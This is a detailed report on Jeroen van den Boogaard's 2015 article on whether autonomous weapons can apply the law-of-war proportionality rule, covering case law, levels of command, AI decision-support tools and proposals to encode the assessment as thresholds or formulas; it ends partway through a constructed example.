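# Jeroen van den Boogaard's "Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems" (2015)

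## What did the article ask, and what does the proportionality rule require?

In *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), the Dutch military lawyer Jeroen van den Boogaard asked whether the proportionality rule makes it unlawful to use weapons that choose and strike targets on their own. The rule is part of the law of war and limits the civilian harm that an attack on a military target may cause. He concluded that autonomous weapons cannot make proportionality assessments alone at the operational or strategic level of command, and that nobody should expect humans to be completely absent from the battlefield in the near future.

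*Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* appeared in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies* on 27 August 2015 (volume 6, issue 2, pages 247 to 283). A 2016 byline on the law blog Opinio Juris lists van den Boogaard as assistant professor of military law at the Netherlands Defence Academy and as lecturer and associate researcher at the Amsterdam Center of International Law, part of the University of Amsterdam. This report takes the article's question and conclusion from its abstract. According to the abstract, he examined aspects of the rule that count against autonomous weapons and others under which civilians might be better off if armies used them. He gave his fullest account of the rule four years after the article, in his doctoral thesis.

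An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person switches it on but does not pick the particular truck or building it hits. Van den Boogaard gave this definition in his 2016 blog post, and the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) use nearly the same wording, as ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* points out. In the same post, he wrote that professional militaries already owned scores of weapons with some degree of autonomy.

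### The wording of the rule

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, does not forbid every attack that kills civilians. A commander may strike a military target knowing that civilians will probably die, but Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, limits how much harm is allowed. It prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", civilian injuries or damage to civilian property, alone or together, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, his account of a 2016 expert meeting in Quebec, that nobody disputes that the rule exists. An ICRC study also treats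 it as customary law, which applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The difficulty is in interpreting the rule's individual words.

*Incidental harm*, or collateral damage, is the death or injury of civilians, or the damage to civilian objects, that an attacker expects from an attack on a military target. The harm need not come directly from the blast. In November 1993 a Bosnian Croat tank shelled the Old Bridge at Mostar until it collapsed. Trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that Bosniak troops had relied on the bridge for supplies. A majority still found the destruction disproportionate, because it left the Muslim residents of an enclave almost without access to food and medicine and because of its psychological impact. Van den Boogaard (2019) observes in his thesis, *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, that the judgment does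 not mention anyone standing on the bridge. The appeal judges did not settle the point, and lawyers still disagree about whether mental illness, lost income and displacement count as incidental harm.

*Military advantage* is the gain on the other side of the comparison. The word "military" excludes political, economic and psychological benefits. On one widely cited view, even forcing an enemy to the negotiating table does not qualify. It is less clear which benefits do count. Gisel compares the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, which recognised only ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened, with a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which counts any consequence that directly helps one's own operations or hinders the enemy's.

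The military advantage must also be "concrete and direct", meaning substantial and fairly close in time. Under the British military manual, "some pious hope" of a better situation in the long run does not count. But several states declared, when they ratified the treaty, that they would measure the advantage of an attack as a whole and not of its separate parts. For example, before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies bombed bridges and fuel dumps around the Pas de Calais, mostly to make the Germans expect the invasion there. The individual raids achieved little, but together they did a great deal to deceive the Germans. Most writers accept this reasoning for an operation with defined limits but not for the whole war, because "concrete and direct" would no longer exclude anything if the advantage were measured that broadly.

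No formula determines when harm is *excessive*, because the commander has to compare things that share no common unit, such as dead civilians and a destroyed radar. In his 2019 thesis, Van den Boogaard breaks the task into steps. The commander assesses the harm and the advantage, gives each a value, compares the values, and then launches, postpones or cancels the attack. He suggests grading both on a five-point scale from marginal to massive. He still expects reasonable commanders to disagree about some attacks, and in those cases none of them breaks the rule. The proportionality rule also has a lower threshold than criminal law. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes an attack a war crime only if the harm would be "clearly excessive", so an attack can be unlawful without being a crime that the court could punish.

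Specialists disagree about close cases. The American scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2006 that the test bans only attacks "in which there is no proportionality at all" between the aim and the expected harm. Van den Boogaard disagrees, and thinks a commander should hold off when the military advantage and the expected harm are balanced. He points out that the drafters required only the military advantage to be "concrete and direct", and that civilians already bear the risk of every honest mistake the military makes. He concedes that the ordinary meaning of "excessive" weighs against his reading. But the ICRC's 1987 commentary supports it, since it gives priority to the civilian population wherever there is reason to hesitate.

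### Why the outcome does not settle the question

The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the proportionality rule refer to what the attacker foresaw, or should have foreseen, before and during the attack, so the number of civilians killed cannot prove a breach. On 12 April 1999 a NATO pilot fired at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a civilian train ran onto the bridge just before the missile struck. Ten civilians reportedly died. In the thesis, van den Boogaard finds that the rule played no part in the first strike, because the pilot had expected no civilians and could not divert the missile in time once the train appeared. The bridge was still standing, so the pilot came round again and hit the train a second time. Van den Boogaard is less sure about this strike, because the pilot could perhaps have waited until he knew that the train had gone.

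An attack may also be unlawful even if it hurts nobody. On 4 August 1995 Croatian artillery fired twelve 130-millimetre shells from about 25 kilometres away at the apartment building of the Serb leader Milan Martić in Knin. A Croatian witness admitted that the chance of hitting him was very slight. The trial judges held that the risk to civilians in the surrounding streets was excessive. The appeal judges faulted them partly for making no findings on actual damage or casualties. Van den Boogaard rejects that criticism as wrong in law, because only the expected harm counts.

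Van den Boogaard treats the attack's likelihood of success as a third factor, alongside civilian harm and military advantage. Killing an enemy general may bring a large advantage, but a strike based on a rumour of where he is sleeping has only a small chance of achieving it, while the neighbours face near-certain danger. Other lawyers reach much the same result by weighting the harm and the advantage by how likely each is.

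The test for proportionality is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The phrase "reasonable commander" comes from criminal law, and one expert at the Quebec meeting wanted to drop the word "commander" from the IHL standard. Gisel records that several others wanted to keep it because the judgement belongs to someone with military training and experience. The experts also disagreed about whether the standard is objective or partly subjective. Rank affects what is reasonable, since a general usually has more information than a lieutenant. But a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to the inexperience of an officer it put in charge.

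An attacker who acts in good faith does not breach the rule if misread intelligence, a wrongly plotted coordinate, a malfunction or a gust of wind leads to civilian harm. But if experience has shown that a weapon's failures cause a certain amount of civilian harm, van den Boogaard thinks the attacker should count that harm from the start.

Outsiders can seldom check a state's proportionality assessments, because states classify them. After North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, the ICC prosecutor asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attackers' position would have expected. The prosecutor reasoned that the attackers had maps and that most of the island's 1,361 residents lived in one area, so the attackers would have foreseen some civilian casualties but not very many. Van den Boogaard objects that the prosecutor had no North Korean plans and inferred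 the attackers' expectations partly from the attack's results. The prosecutor's finding that the evidence did not support a criminal case therefore leaves open whether North Korea broke the IHL rule.

### Distinction and precautions

Proportionality is separate from two related rules, distinction and the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, and proportionality applies only when they do. During the siege of Sarajevo, Bosnian Serb forces shelled a football match with a crowd of about 200, including soldiers and children. The tribunal remarked that the attack would have been disproportionate even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers. The lawyer Rogier Bartels, whom van den Boogaard quotes at length, considers this remark unnecessary because the gunners could not see whom they were hitting, which already made the attack indiscriminate.

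Article 57 requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take practical steps known as precautions in attack. They must verify the target, warn civilians where circumstances permit and, as the ICRC summarises it, choose the objective least dangerous to civilians when they have a choice. An attack that passes the proportionality test can still be unlawful if the attacker skipped a feasible step that would have spared civilians.

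Article 57 connects the two rules by making the proportionality assessment one of the precautions. Planners must refrain from an attack if they expect excessive harm, and whoever carries it out must cancel or suspend it if it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. A pilot who finds a busy market beside the target must therefore reconsider the attack, even if headquarters has approved it.

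### Three levels of command

Van den Boogaard's conclusion concerns the operational and strategic levels, so it depends on how armies divide decisions among levels of command. The examples show how much the same legal question differs from one level to another.

| Level | What commanders decide there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Single engagements | A soldier clearing a house sees an enemy fighter in a room with civilians and has a second to decide whether to throw a grenade |
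| Operational | Planned attacks and major operations | A headquarters staff plans the capture of a town, with strikes on the depots and command posts around it |
| Strategic | The whole military campaign | A defence ministry estimates the civilian deaths from an air war before approving it |

Some states say that only the commander on the scene makes a proportionality assessment, not the soldier with the grenade, but Van den Boogaard calls that incorrect. The strategic example resembles a real case. Two months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British defence ministry used earlier operations to estimate that an air campaign would kill around 150 civilians and injure 500. He welcomes the attempt to learn from experience but notes that the published inquiry did not compare those figures with any military advantage, and without that comparison an estimate of harm is worthless as a proportionality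 assessment.

In a passage from the 2015 article that Gisel quotes, van den Boogaard held that commanders must estimate both advantage and harm at all three levels. The choice of level can change whether an attack is judged proportionate. On 23 April 1999 NATO bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed between 10 and 17 civilians. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor considered the toll high but not clearly disproportionate, because it saw the building as one part of a much larger attack on Yugoslavia's command network. Van den Boogaard complains that the committee never explained whether it had also counted the civilians harmed in the rest of that attack. An assessment that counts the advantage of a whole operation should also count the harm from the whole operation, and the ICRC takes the same position.

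The considerations also differ by level of command. Van den Boogaard writes in the thesis that a planner at the operational level has to allow for weapons that fail at a known rate, intelligence that will sometimes be wrong, and knock-on effects such as environmental damage. Little of this enters into a decision about a single strike. A patrol leader whose unit is surrounded may give weight to his own soldiers' survival in a way that a campaign planner may not.

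### The dispute of 2012 to 2015

When van den Boogaard wrote, lawyers and campaigners had been arguing for about three years over whether an autonomous weapon could ever satisfy this rule. Some saw proportionality as an obstacle to any lawful use, arguing that weighing lives against military gain takes human judgement, which a machine lacks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a ban before such weapons arrived, and states began discussing the subject at the UN in Geneva in 2014. On the other side, Schmitt had published *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), subtitled as a reply to the critics. In the spring of 2015, the debate turned to proportionality in particular on the German international law site Völkerrechtsblog. There, Crootof argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* (2015) that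 the crucial question was how best to regulate the weapons, not whether to prohibit them as unlawful in themselves. On 27 May, Völkerrechtsblog published *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), a response to her and another contributor, Sebastian Wuschka. Van den Boogaard's article came out on 27 August.

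## Why did the article say that weapons cannot make the assessment alone?

*Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* concludes only that autonomous weapons cannot assess proportionality "on their own" at the operational and strategic levels. This conclusion does not cover single engagements, where such a weapon would fire, or make every use of one unlawful. Van den Boogaard also held that commanders must assess proportionality at all three levels, so an army that left individual engagements to machines would still need people to make the operational and strategic assessments. That fits his prediction that humans will not vanish from the battlefield soon.

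### The arguments on each side

Later scholarship cites pages 261 and 267 of the article for the argument that a weapon is unlikely to manage the proportionality analysis, because the law does not clearly define military advantage or excessive harm, and both depend on context and the commander's own assessment. In his 2019 thesis, van den Boogaard also cites the article's last page, where he questions whether anyone should trust a weapon to decide that civilian harm is excessive. He writes that such a weapon is only a very sophisticated "pocket-calculator", a comparison he takes from the jurist Frits Kalshoven.

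Better software could resolve the doubt about whether weapons can make the assessment, but not necessarily the doubt about whether to trust them with it, which is partly about who ought to decide.

Van den Boogaard was more hopeful about part of the task. In March 2016 he wrote a post for Opinio Juris about the expert meeting of 15 and 16 March that the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* covers. He expected that complex algorithms might enable a weapon to reliably identify the military advantage of attacking a certain target, because computers, data storage and communications were progressing exponentially and he saw no reason to think weapons would be an exception. He was extrapolating from progress in hardware rather than drawing on tests of any system.

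The post need not contradict the argument that military advantage depends too much on context for a machine to assess, because he was writing about what the destruction of a target would contribute to "the military advantage of an operation". Somebody must already have chosen the operation and its aim. Once a headquarters has decided to cut an enemy's fuel supply, software might rank the depots by how much fuel each one holds. That ranking would not determine whether cutting the fuel supply is worth the civilian deaths it will cause.

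Van den Boogaard saw no legal obstacle to using autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, such as below the surface of the high seas. A weapon hunting enemy submarines there would have no incidental harm to weigh, so it would not need to assess proportionality. It would still have to recognise a lawful target, and he thought it unclear whether autonomous weapons could do that reliably. He also reported a fear that weapons that learn from earlier operations would choose their targets unpredictably.

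The article also examined ways autonomous weapons might better protect civilians, and van den Boogaard's thesis describes one possible benefit. Researchers could ask large numbers of soldiers and civilians how much civilian harm they would accept in a series of hypothetical attacks. Artificial intelligence could then vary the circumstances repeatedly to narrow the grey area between acceptable and excessive harm, and commanders could consult the results. Van den Boogaard still thought this was unlikely to make proportionality an objective rule. The proposal would also help a human decide at least as much as it would help a weapon.

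One can infer another benefit from his reasoning. He allows a patrol leader whose unit is surrounded to give some weight to his soldiers' survival. A machine without a crew has no life to save, so it could hold its fire and be destroyed where a frightened soldier would shoot. However, the ICRC wrote in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI that these technologies often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer.

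### What the weapon would have to do

Van den Boogaard sets out four steps (assess, value, compare, decide) that show where a machine might fail. He grades harm and advantage as marginal, minor, medium, major or massive. Earlier writers had used three grades, which he considered too few for the variety of real combat.

Software could do much of the grading. Wright, one of those earlier writers, suggested that armies might treat two to four civilian casualties as moderate and five or more as substantial. Van den Boogaard thinks states could develop similar guidelines for harm, but he finds military advantage harder to standardise because it depends so much on the situation. He mentions a proposal to award points for a target's importance to each side and its distance, and thinks sophisticated militaries might build something similar for planned attacks. He warns that the method may be useless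 when events move fast. He also wants any such score to guide commanders, not authorise attacks, and to be followed by a common-sense check.

Comparing advantage with harm is the harder step. On a grid with grades of advantage along one side and grades of harm along the other, lawful and unlawful attacks are separated by a zone in which reasonable commanders may differ, rather than by a sharp line. This complicates training a machine from examples, because two competent officers could label the same attack differently without either being wrong.

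The zone does not run straight across the grid either. Where an attack promises only a marginal advantage, van den Boogaard thinks the commander should call it off even if the harm is also marginal, because such a small advantage is probably not "concrete and direct". At the other end, the law forbids an attacker to treat several separate targets in a town as one and bombard the whole area, however large the advantage.

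Whether an attack is proportionate can also depend on its chance of success. Van den Boogaard rejects the view in the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare that an outcome counts as expected if it is more likely than not. He wants commanders to be "pretty sure" or "very confident". His example is the American effort to kill Saddam Hussein and other Iraqi leaders from the air in 2003. Marc Garlasco, a former US chief of high-value targeting, said that 50 strikes killed a couple of hundred civilians and hit none of the intended targets. The table applies van den Boogaard's reasoning to four cases.

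| Expected advantage | Expected harm | Chance of success | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Medium | High | The rule probably permits the attack |
| Major | Medium | Very small | The harm is excessive |
| Marginal | Marginal | High | The harm is probably excessive |
| Equal in weight to the harm | Equal in weight to the advantage | High | Postpone or cancel |

Probability is the part of this scheme that best suits a computer, provided its information is sound. The tie-break in the last row, which is to hold fire if the two sides balance, is also simple to state, but recognising that they balance remains difficult.

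The tie-break is open to dispute. Besides the wording of the rule and the risk of honest mistakes, van den Boogaard cites the rule's place in the part of the treaty that protects civilians, and the separate duty to take "constant care" to spare them. He also relies on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which principles of humanity protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. He concedes that advanced armed forces already plan for the worst case for civilians, so civilians do not bear most of the risk of error. In a later book on the same subject, van den Boogaard (2023) again argued for an interpretation of the rule that gives civilians more protection.

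### The same tank at two levels

An attack on a single target shows why the level of command matters. In the thesis, van den Boogaard imagines an enemy battle tank in a village. The attacker doesn't plan to capture the village, but the tank is likely to threaten the attacker's troops soon, and an aircraft can destroy it with one precision strike. The assessment belongs entirely to the tactical level because it weighs only the enemy's loss of the tank against the harm from that strike.

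If the attacker does intend to take the village, and the tank is one of forty targets, the advantage becomes control of the village, and perhaps of the road through it, rather than the destruction of one tank. The harm grows as well, because the planner must count the effects of all forty strikes on the villagers.

Some of that harm cannot be foreseen by considering each strike alone. If one missile in twenty goes astray (an invented figure), the pilot who attacks the tank can reasonably expect to hit it, but the planner of forty strikes should expect two to miss. If the intelligence is wrong about one target in ten, four strikes will hit something that was not a military target. The planner must also consider later effects, such as several individually acceptable strikes together cutting off the village's water. Van den Boogaard would include mental harm too, where reliable reports or past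 experience make it foreseeable.

Some cases fall in between. An attack on one anti-aircraft battery may be a small operation, but it can open the airspace to later operations. Van den Boogaard accepts that the attacker may count this wider advantage, as long as the attacker also counts civilian harm more widely.

Cameras on a weapon circling above the village might show the tank, the houses and the people in the street, but they would not show why the army wants the village or what the other thirty-nine strikes will do. This is the best reason to think the weapon could not make the wider assessment on its own.

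But a human pilot would not learn these things by looking out of the cockpit either. Both pilot and machine depend on headquarters, which could send its plans and estimates to a machine as easily as to a pilot, so missing information is not a permanent obstacle. The argument has to rest instead on the claim that people must decide what the operation is for and how many civilian lives that purpose is worth. Van den Boogaard's doubts about the "pocket-calculator" are relevant to this claim, but they do not prove that a machine could never imitate that judgement.

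His choice of levels also made the conclusion easier to defend, because autonomous weapons are usually defined as selecting and attacking targets rather than planning campaigns. The more contested case is a weapon that finds a family beside the tank in the village. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, likewise avoids a blanket verdict, arguing that autonomous weapons may fail to comply with IHL in certain circumstances, that states are unlikely to ban them, and that the law therefore needs adjusting.

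### An assessment before a war

Real assessments above the tactical level are hard to find. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war published parts of one, including the defence ministry's estimate that air attacks would kill 150 civilians and injure 500. The ministry based those figures on operations over Iraq in 1998 and 1999, and officials warned that they had not yet defined the targets well enough for a proper estimate of the whole campaign.

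For the ground war, they used experience from the Second World War and expected street fighting in Basra to cause another 200 to 2,000 civilian casualties, depending on its length, the circumstances and how careful the troops were. The chief of the defence staff, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, expected civilian casualties in the "low hundreds". Van den Boogaard doubts that the Second World War figures were still relevant after decades of change in weapons and tactics.

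A computer could make this sort of projection, and might make it better. But British officials also considered questions less suited to calculation: whether Iraqi forces would use human shields or chemical weapons, how safe civilians would be after the fighting, and how many people would suffer if Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Van den Boogaard finds it difficult to see how preventing a government's future crimes could count as a concrete and direct military advantage, and someone has to settle that legal question before any calculation can begin.

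The example is limited as evidence, partly because the military advantage is missing. In addition, Van den Boogaard thinks the analysis probably concerned the separate law on whether a state may go to war at all. It shows which considerations enter at the strategic level but not how a commander should weigh them under IHL.

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia offers little more help. It noted that NATO aircraft had flown 10,484 strike missions and released 23,614 munitions, and that about 500 civilians had apparently died. It concluded that these figures did not suggest a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. Van den Boogaard observes that the committee never explained what standard it used. In any case, counting munitions and deaths after a war cannot replace judging the expected harm and advantage before it. A programmer looking for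 examples of correct strategic assessments would find very few.

### Software that advises commanders

Since 2015, armies have used AI to help plan attacks without letting a weapon make the whole decision. A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations about targets but does not attack. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes systems that combine satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications, identify patterns of enemy movement, and help estimate civilian harm. In this policy note, written for an international commission set up by the Dutch government, she concentrates on the risks but accepts that such tools can also help protect civilians.

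Software can inform the commander's assessment by reporting that "about six people are probably in the building". If it instead reports that "the attack is proportionate", it has already made the comparison, and the commander is left to accept or reject the result.

There is a stronger case against letting a weapon decide whether an attack is proportionate than against letting it supply an estimate. A machine-learning system derives its answer from patterns in earlier data, while the law requires a judgment about a particular attack, at a particular time and for a particular purpose. Harm and advantage also have no natural common unit, so the designers must choose how much harm a given advantage justifies, whether or not they notice that they are doing so. A commander who receives a one-word answer may never see that choice. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence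 in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) similarly says that users must weigh a system's results in the current situation, comparing the detected threat with the risks of the response, and that this will usually involve human control.

Militaries already used computer programs to predict collateral damage when van den Boogaard wrote his thesis, and he insisted that people interpret the output with "sound human judgment". Dorsey explains how software estimates can weaken that judgement. In the targeting process she describes, staff compare the available weapons and their effects before the commander assigns forces to the attack. If software produces a casualty estimate during that comparison, the commander may stay close to that number even when new information suggests a different one, an effect known as anchoring. People may also trust a machine's advice too readily, which is called automation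 bias. Over the years, officers who always follow the advice may lose the skill to judge without it.

Dorsey's concern goes beyond AI. Some militaries use a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a superior. She quotes an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that soldiers could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, with 20 civilians killed as collateral damage. People set that policy, so humans can replace judgement with a number without AI, although software that produces targets quickly can multiply the consequences. Dorsey reports that target lists have grown so long that staff under time pressure skipped the steps meant to verify them.

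Van den Boogaard's five grades come close to the practice she criticises. In the thesis, he suggests that armed forces could connect the grades to the casualty estimates they already use to decide when an attack needs higher approval. His warning that the result should guide the decision and not authorise the attack is therefore essential. A threshold that sends difficult cases to a general can protect civilians, but it endangers them if officers treat everything beneath it as lawful.

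Researchers who test AI may also be tempted to rely on a casualty cut-off. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) presents a benchmark for the targeting behaviour of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The benchmark measures the models against legal rules and uses the casualty cut-off value to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. These thresholds make the models' behaviour easier to compare, but a model could stay below them and still choose an attack whose military advantage was too small to justify the deaths.

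Dorsey sometimes overstates the contrast between people and machines. She writes that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty, but she also describes systems that use probabilistic modelling, which expresses uncertainty. Her argument about the commander's behaviour is more persuasive, though it draws partly on general research into human bias and on press reports rather than on a measured comparison of proportionality decisions made with and without AI.

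Decision-support systems can take over parts of the assessment, as van den Boogaard expected, while a person remains responsible for the whole. This is consistent with his conclusion that weapons cannot make the assessment "on their own", but those words are less reassuring when an officer approves a list of targets too long to check. The officer is present and legally responsible, but has not assessed whether any particular attack on the list is proportionate.

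## Can a human judge proportionality in advance, or can the judgement be programmed?

A weapon may not need to assess proportionality. Article 57 puts the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and several lawyers answer the doubts about machines by pointing out that those people are human. On their view, a commander can make an advance assessment, judging proportionality before activating the weapon and setting limits on what it may then do. If every attack possible within those limits would be proportionate, the weapon's own lack of judgement does not matter legally.

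### The exchange on Völkerrechtsblog

Three contributors debated this question in the spring of 2015. Rieke Arendt quotes Sebastian Wuschka as saying that autonomous weapons "can never be entrusted" with proportionality assessments because they are not human. He concluded that any use of them would break the law. Crootof agreed that no artificial intelligence of the day could reason like a human, but thought Wuschka had confused the weapon with the commander, since the "reasonable commander" standard applies to the officer who decides to deploy the weapon. She also took Wuschka to assume that programmers must foresee every possible situation in war, and replied that the law requires only that people use a weapon lawfully given what they know when they deploy it.

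Her main example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. Whoever launches it does not know which radars it will hit, but the commander knows that it will attack only radars, in a set area and for a limited time, and can check beforehand whether anything it might do there would be disproportionate. She advised commanders not to send such weapons on long unsupervised missions, into unknown territory, or anywhere else they might respond unpredictably.

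Arendt, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Potsdam, replied on 27 May that the Harpy was not autonomous in the legally relevant sense. It fires when a signal matches its settings, so the same input always produces the same output, and the people who launch it remain responsible for the precautions. A truly autonomous weapon would have some discretion and might, for example, pass over the first radar it found and strike the third. She reasoned that because such a machine chooses its own targets, it also makes the final proportionality assessment.

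She did not conclude that the weapons were unlawful. Computer programs already simulated the effects of attacks, and planners could assign values to particular targets before the mission, so she saw no inherent problem in estimating harm and advantage. But nobody had found a way to weigh one against the other numerically. Until somebody did, an autonomous weapon could lawfully make only attacks for which it predicted no civilian harm.

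Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Under the usual definition of autonomy, the Harpy counts as autonomous, and Crootof's answer applies to it. Arendt's claim that the duty passes to the machine is harder to accept, because a machine cannot owe legal duties. Discretion does make a weapon less predictable, but that is a reason for a commander not to launch it. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025), the ICRC insists that human commanders and combatants must fulfil the obligations and answer for the result. Arendt's restriction to attacks that harm no civilians also depends on the weapon detecting every civilian nearby.

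### Planning before the launch

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, made the case for advance assessment in more detail. He argued that no rule of IHL requires a weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians or to calculate proportionality. The law requires the effects of an attack to be lawful, whether through the weapon's abilities or through the way people use it.

NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases. Staff analyse the commander's goals, develop and approve targets, compare the available weapons, assign one, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results. They consider civilian harm at several points. Planners may spot a risk to civilians while studying the target, and they must reject any weapon likely to cause excessive harm. The unit that carries out the attack then goes through similar steps in finer detail, checking, for example, the daily movements of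 civilians and how a munition fragments.

Roorda thinks the most important decision comes at the "point of no return", after which humans can no longer influence the violence. A sniper reaches that point when pulling the trigger, while for a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a machine sent to hunt tanks in a certain area, it comes when the machine sets off, perhaps long before it fires.

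At that point the decision-maker needs to know the situation, how it might change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon will behave, how reliable the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. An officer who is unsure can limit the weapon to a smaller area, a shorter mission or fewer types of target, warn civilians, or choose another weapon. Roorda noticed the paradox that a more sophisticated weapon could operate lawfully in more complicated places, but commanders may restrict it more tightly because they cannot tell how it will respond.

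Van den Boogaard returned to this argument in 2021, writing with Roorda. They wrote that the debate had been too narrow from the start because it focused on the weapon and neglected other ways people control the effects of force. In their view, human decisions before, during and even after a weapon's use could satisfy the legal requirement of control.

This answers the claim that nobody assesses proportionality when an autonomous weapon attacks. It is weaker evidence that somebody assesses it well, because Roorda relied on doctrine, which describes what staff should do. Dorsey's account of skipped checks suggests that they do not always do it.

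### Putting a number on a target

Humans who assess proportionality in advance must give the weapon their assessment in a form it can use, and the simplest is a number. Schmitt suggested in 2013 that humans could program a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target, such as "X for a tank". He thought machines could estimate civilian harm about as reliably as existing methods but would be unlikely, in the near future, to judge military advantage well. Attacking a command post brings more military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and attacking a tank brings more when it is firing on friendly troops than when it is far from the front.

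His ceiling would therefore be very conservative, and operators could change it as the war developed. The weapon might also raise the ceiling in circumstances that programmers had specified, for example if it found a concentration of tanks instead of one, or adjust it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front.

Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, had already asked whose judgement such a program would contain. He described a general who watched two hours of live video in his office on another continent and then ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. The general thought the civilians should have known that the compound had become a legitimate target, because insurgents had been coming and going with weapons in plain view. Wagner found that reasoning debatable at the very least. If a senior officer can apply the law so questionably, it is unclear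 whose analysis should be programmed to decide many later attacks. Wagner expected fully autonomous weapons to be usable only against remote targets with little chance of civilian involvement, which would exclude them from most operations.

The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) accepts that no machine with less than human intelligence can decide what harm is excessive, but he thinks humans can often decide for it beforehand. He is writing about the ethical principle of proportionality, though he uses the legal wording. He offers three solutions. A military can use the weapons where there are no civilians, which is the case for most naval and almost all aerial targets. It can send them against a specific target after a commander has decided how much civilian harm is acceptable, much as it sends a pilot. Or it can attach a "price tag" to a whole class of targets. For example, commanders would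 decide every few days how many civilian lives the destruction of any tank in a given sector could justify.

The price tag would reflect only the minimum value of destroying such equipment. If a tank were blocking the main road of an offensive, the weapon would not account for the extra advantage of destroying it, and would attack less readily than a human might. Zając admits exceptions to this minimum, since destroying a tank achieves little if the enemy is about to surrender, or if the crew has abandoned it and the weapon cannot detect that.

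Critics object that no factory or tank is "worth x civilians". Zając replies that nobody can defend a precise figure such as 241, but reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one usually is not. The reply is persuasive at the extremes, but a programmer has to choose a number between one and a hundred, where reasonable commanders disagree most.

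Researchers in the Netherlands have gone further and written the comparison as a formula. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a hypothetical targeting system that permits an attack only if

expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ *p*

where *p* is the point at which harm becomes excessive. People would first score a set of possible outcomes for how far each one serves values such as military advantage or civilian life. A machine-learning model would learn from those scores to rate new outcomes, and the system would combine the ratings with the probability of each outcome. Neural networks might do the estimating, while explicit rules would carry out the legal tests so that people could see why an attack passed or failed.

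With invented figures, a harm of 2 and an advantage of 4 give a ratio of 0.5, which passes if *p* is 0.6. If the people who scored the examples had given slightly lower scores for advantage, and it came out at 3, the ratio would be 0.67 and the attack would fail the test, even though the civilians and the target were the same.

The formula for minimising harm also contains a legal choice. It selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, so the system would choose a bomb with harm 2 and advantage 10 over one with harm 1 and advantage 4, although the first is expected to do twice the harm. Kwik and colleagues defend this on the ground that commanders need not take a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, but deciding how much is too much is again a value judgement.

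*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) presented the framework in a journal, still as a hypothetical system. A related working paper, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Tomasz Zurek, Taylor Woodcock and colleagues, offers a weighting model to advise human decision-makers. Woodcock later studied how such software affects legal reasoning. According to the Asser Institute (2023), the research centre in The Hague that published the working paper, she concluded that decision-support systems cannot currently make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires.

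All of these proposals leave part of the judgement to people.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | What a human must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt's ceiling | Type of target, expected civilian harm, a few battlefield conditions | Attack or hold fire | How much harm the target justifies, and when to change the figure |
| Zając's targeted strike | One chosen target, a ceiling, a time limit, expected harm | Attack or hold fire | What this target is worth to this operation |
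| Zając's price tag | Class of target, sector, current ceiling, expected harm | Attack or hold fire | The least that any such target is worth there |
| Kwik and colleagues' framework | Intelligence, possible attacks, their likely results, the commander's goals | Permitted attacks, ranked by military advantage | The goals, the example scores and the threshold *p* |
| Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues' model | Expected harm and expected advantage | A comparison for a human to consider | How much weight each side deserves, and whether to act on the result |

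### When the assessment goes stale

A constructed example shows what can go wrong even if the weapon works perfectly. At six in the morning, a commander launches a weapon to find and destroy an enemy radar. The radar guides missiles that cover a valley helicopters are due to fly through at nine. The commander decides that opening the route justifies up to two expected civilian deaths and programs that limit into the weapon.

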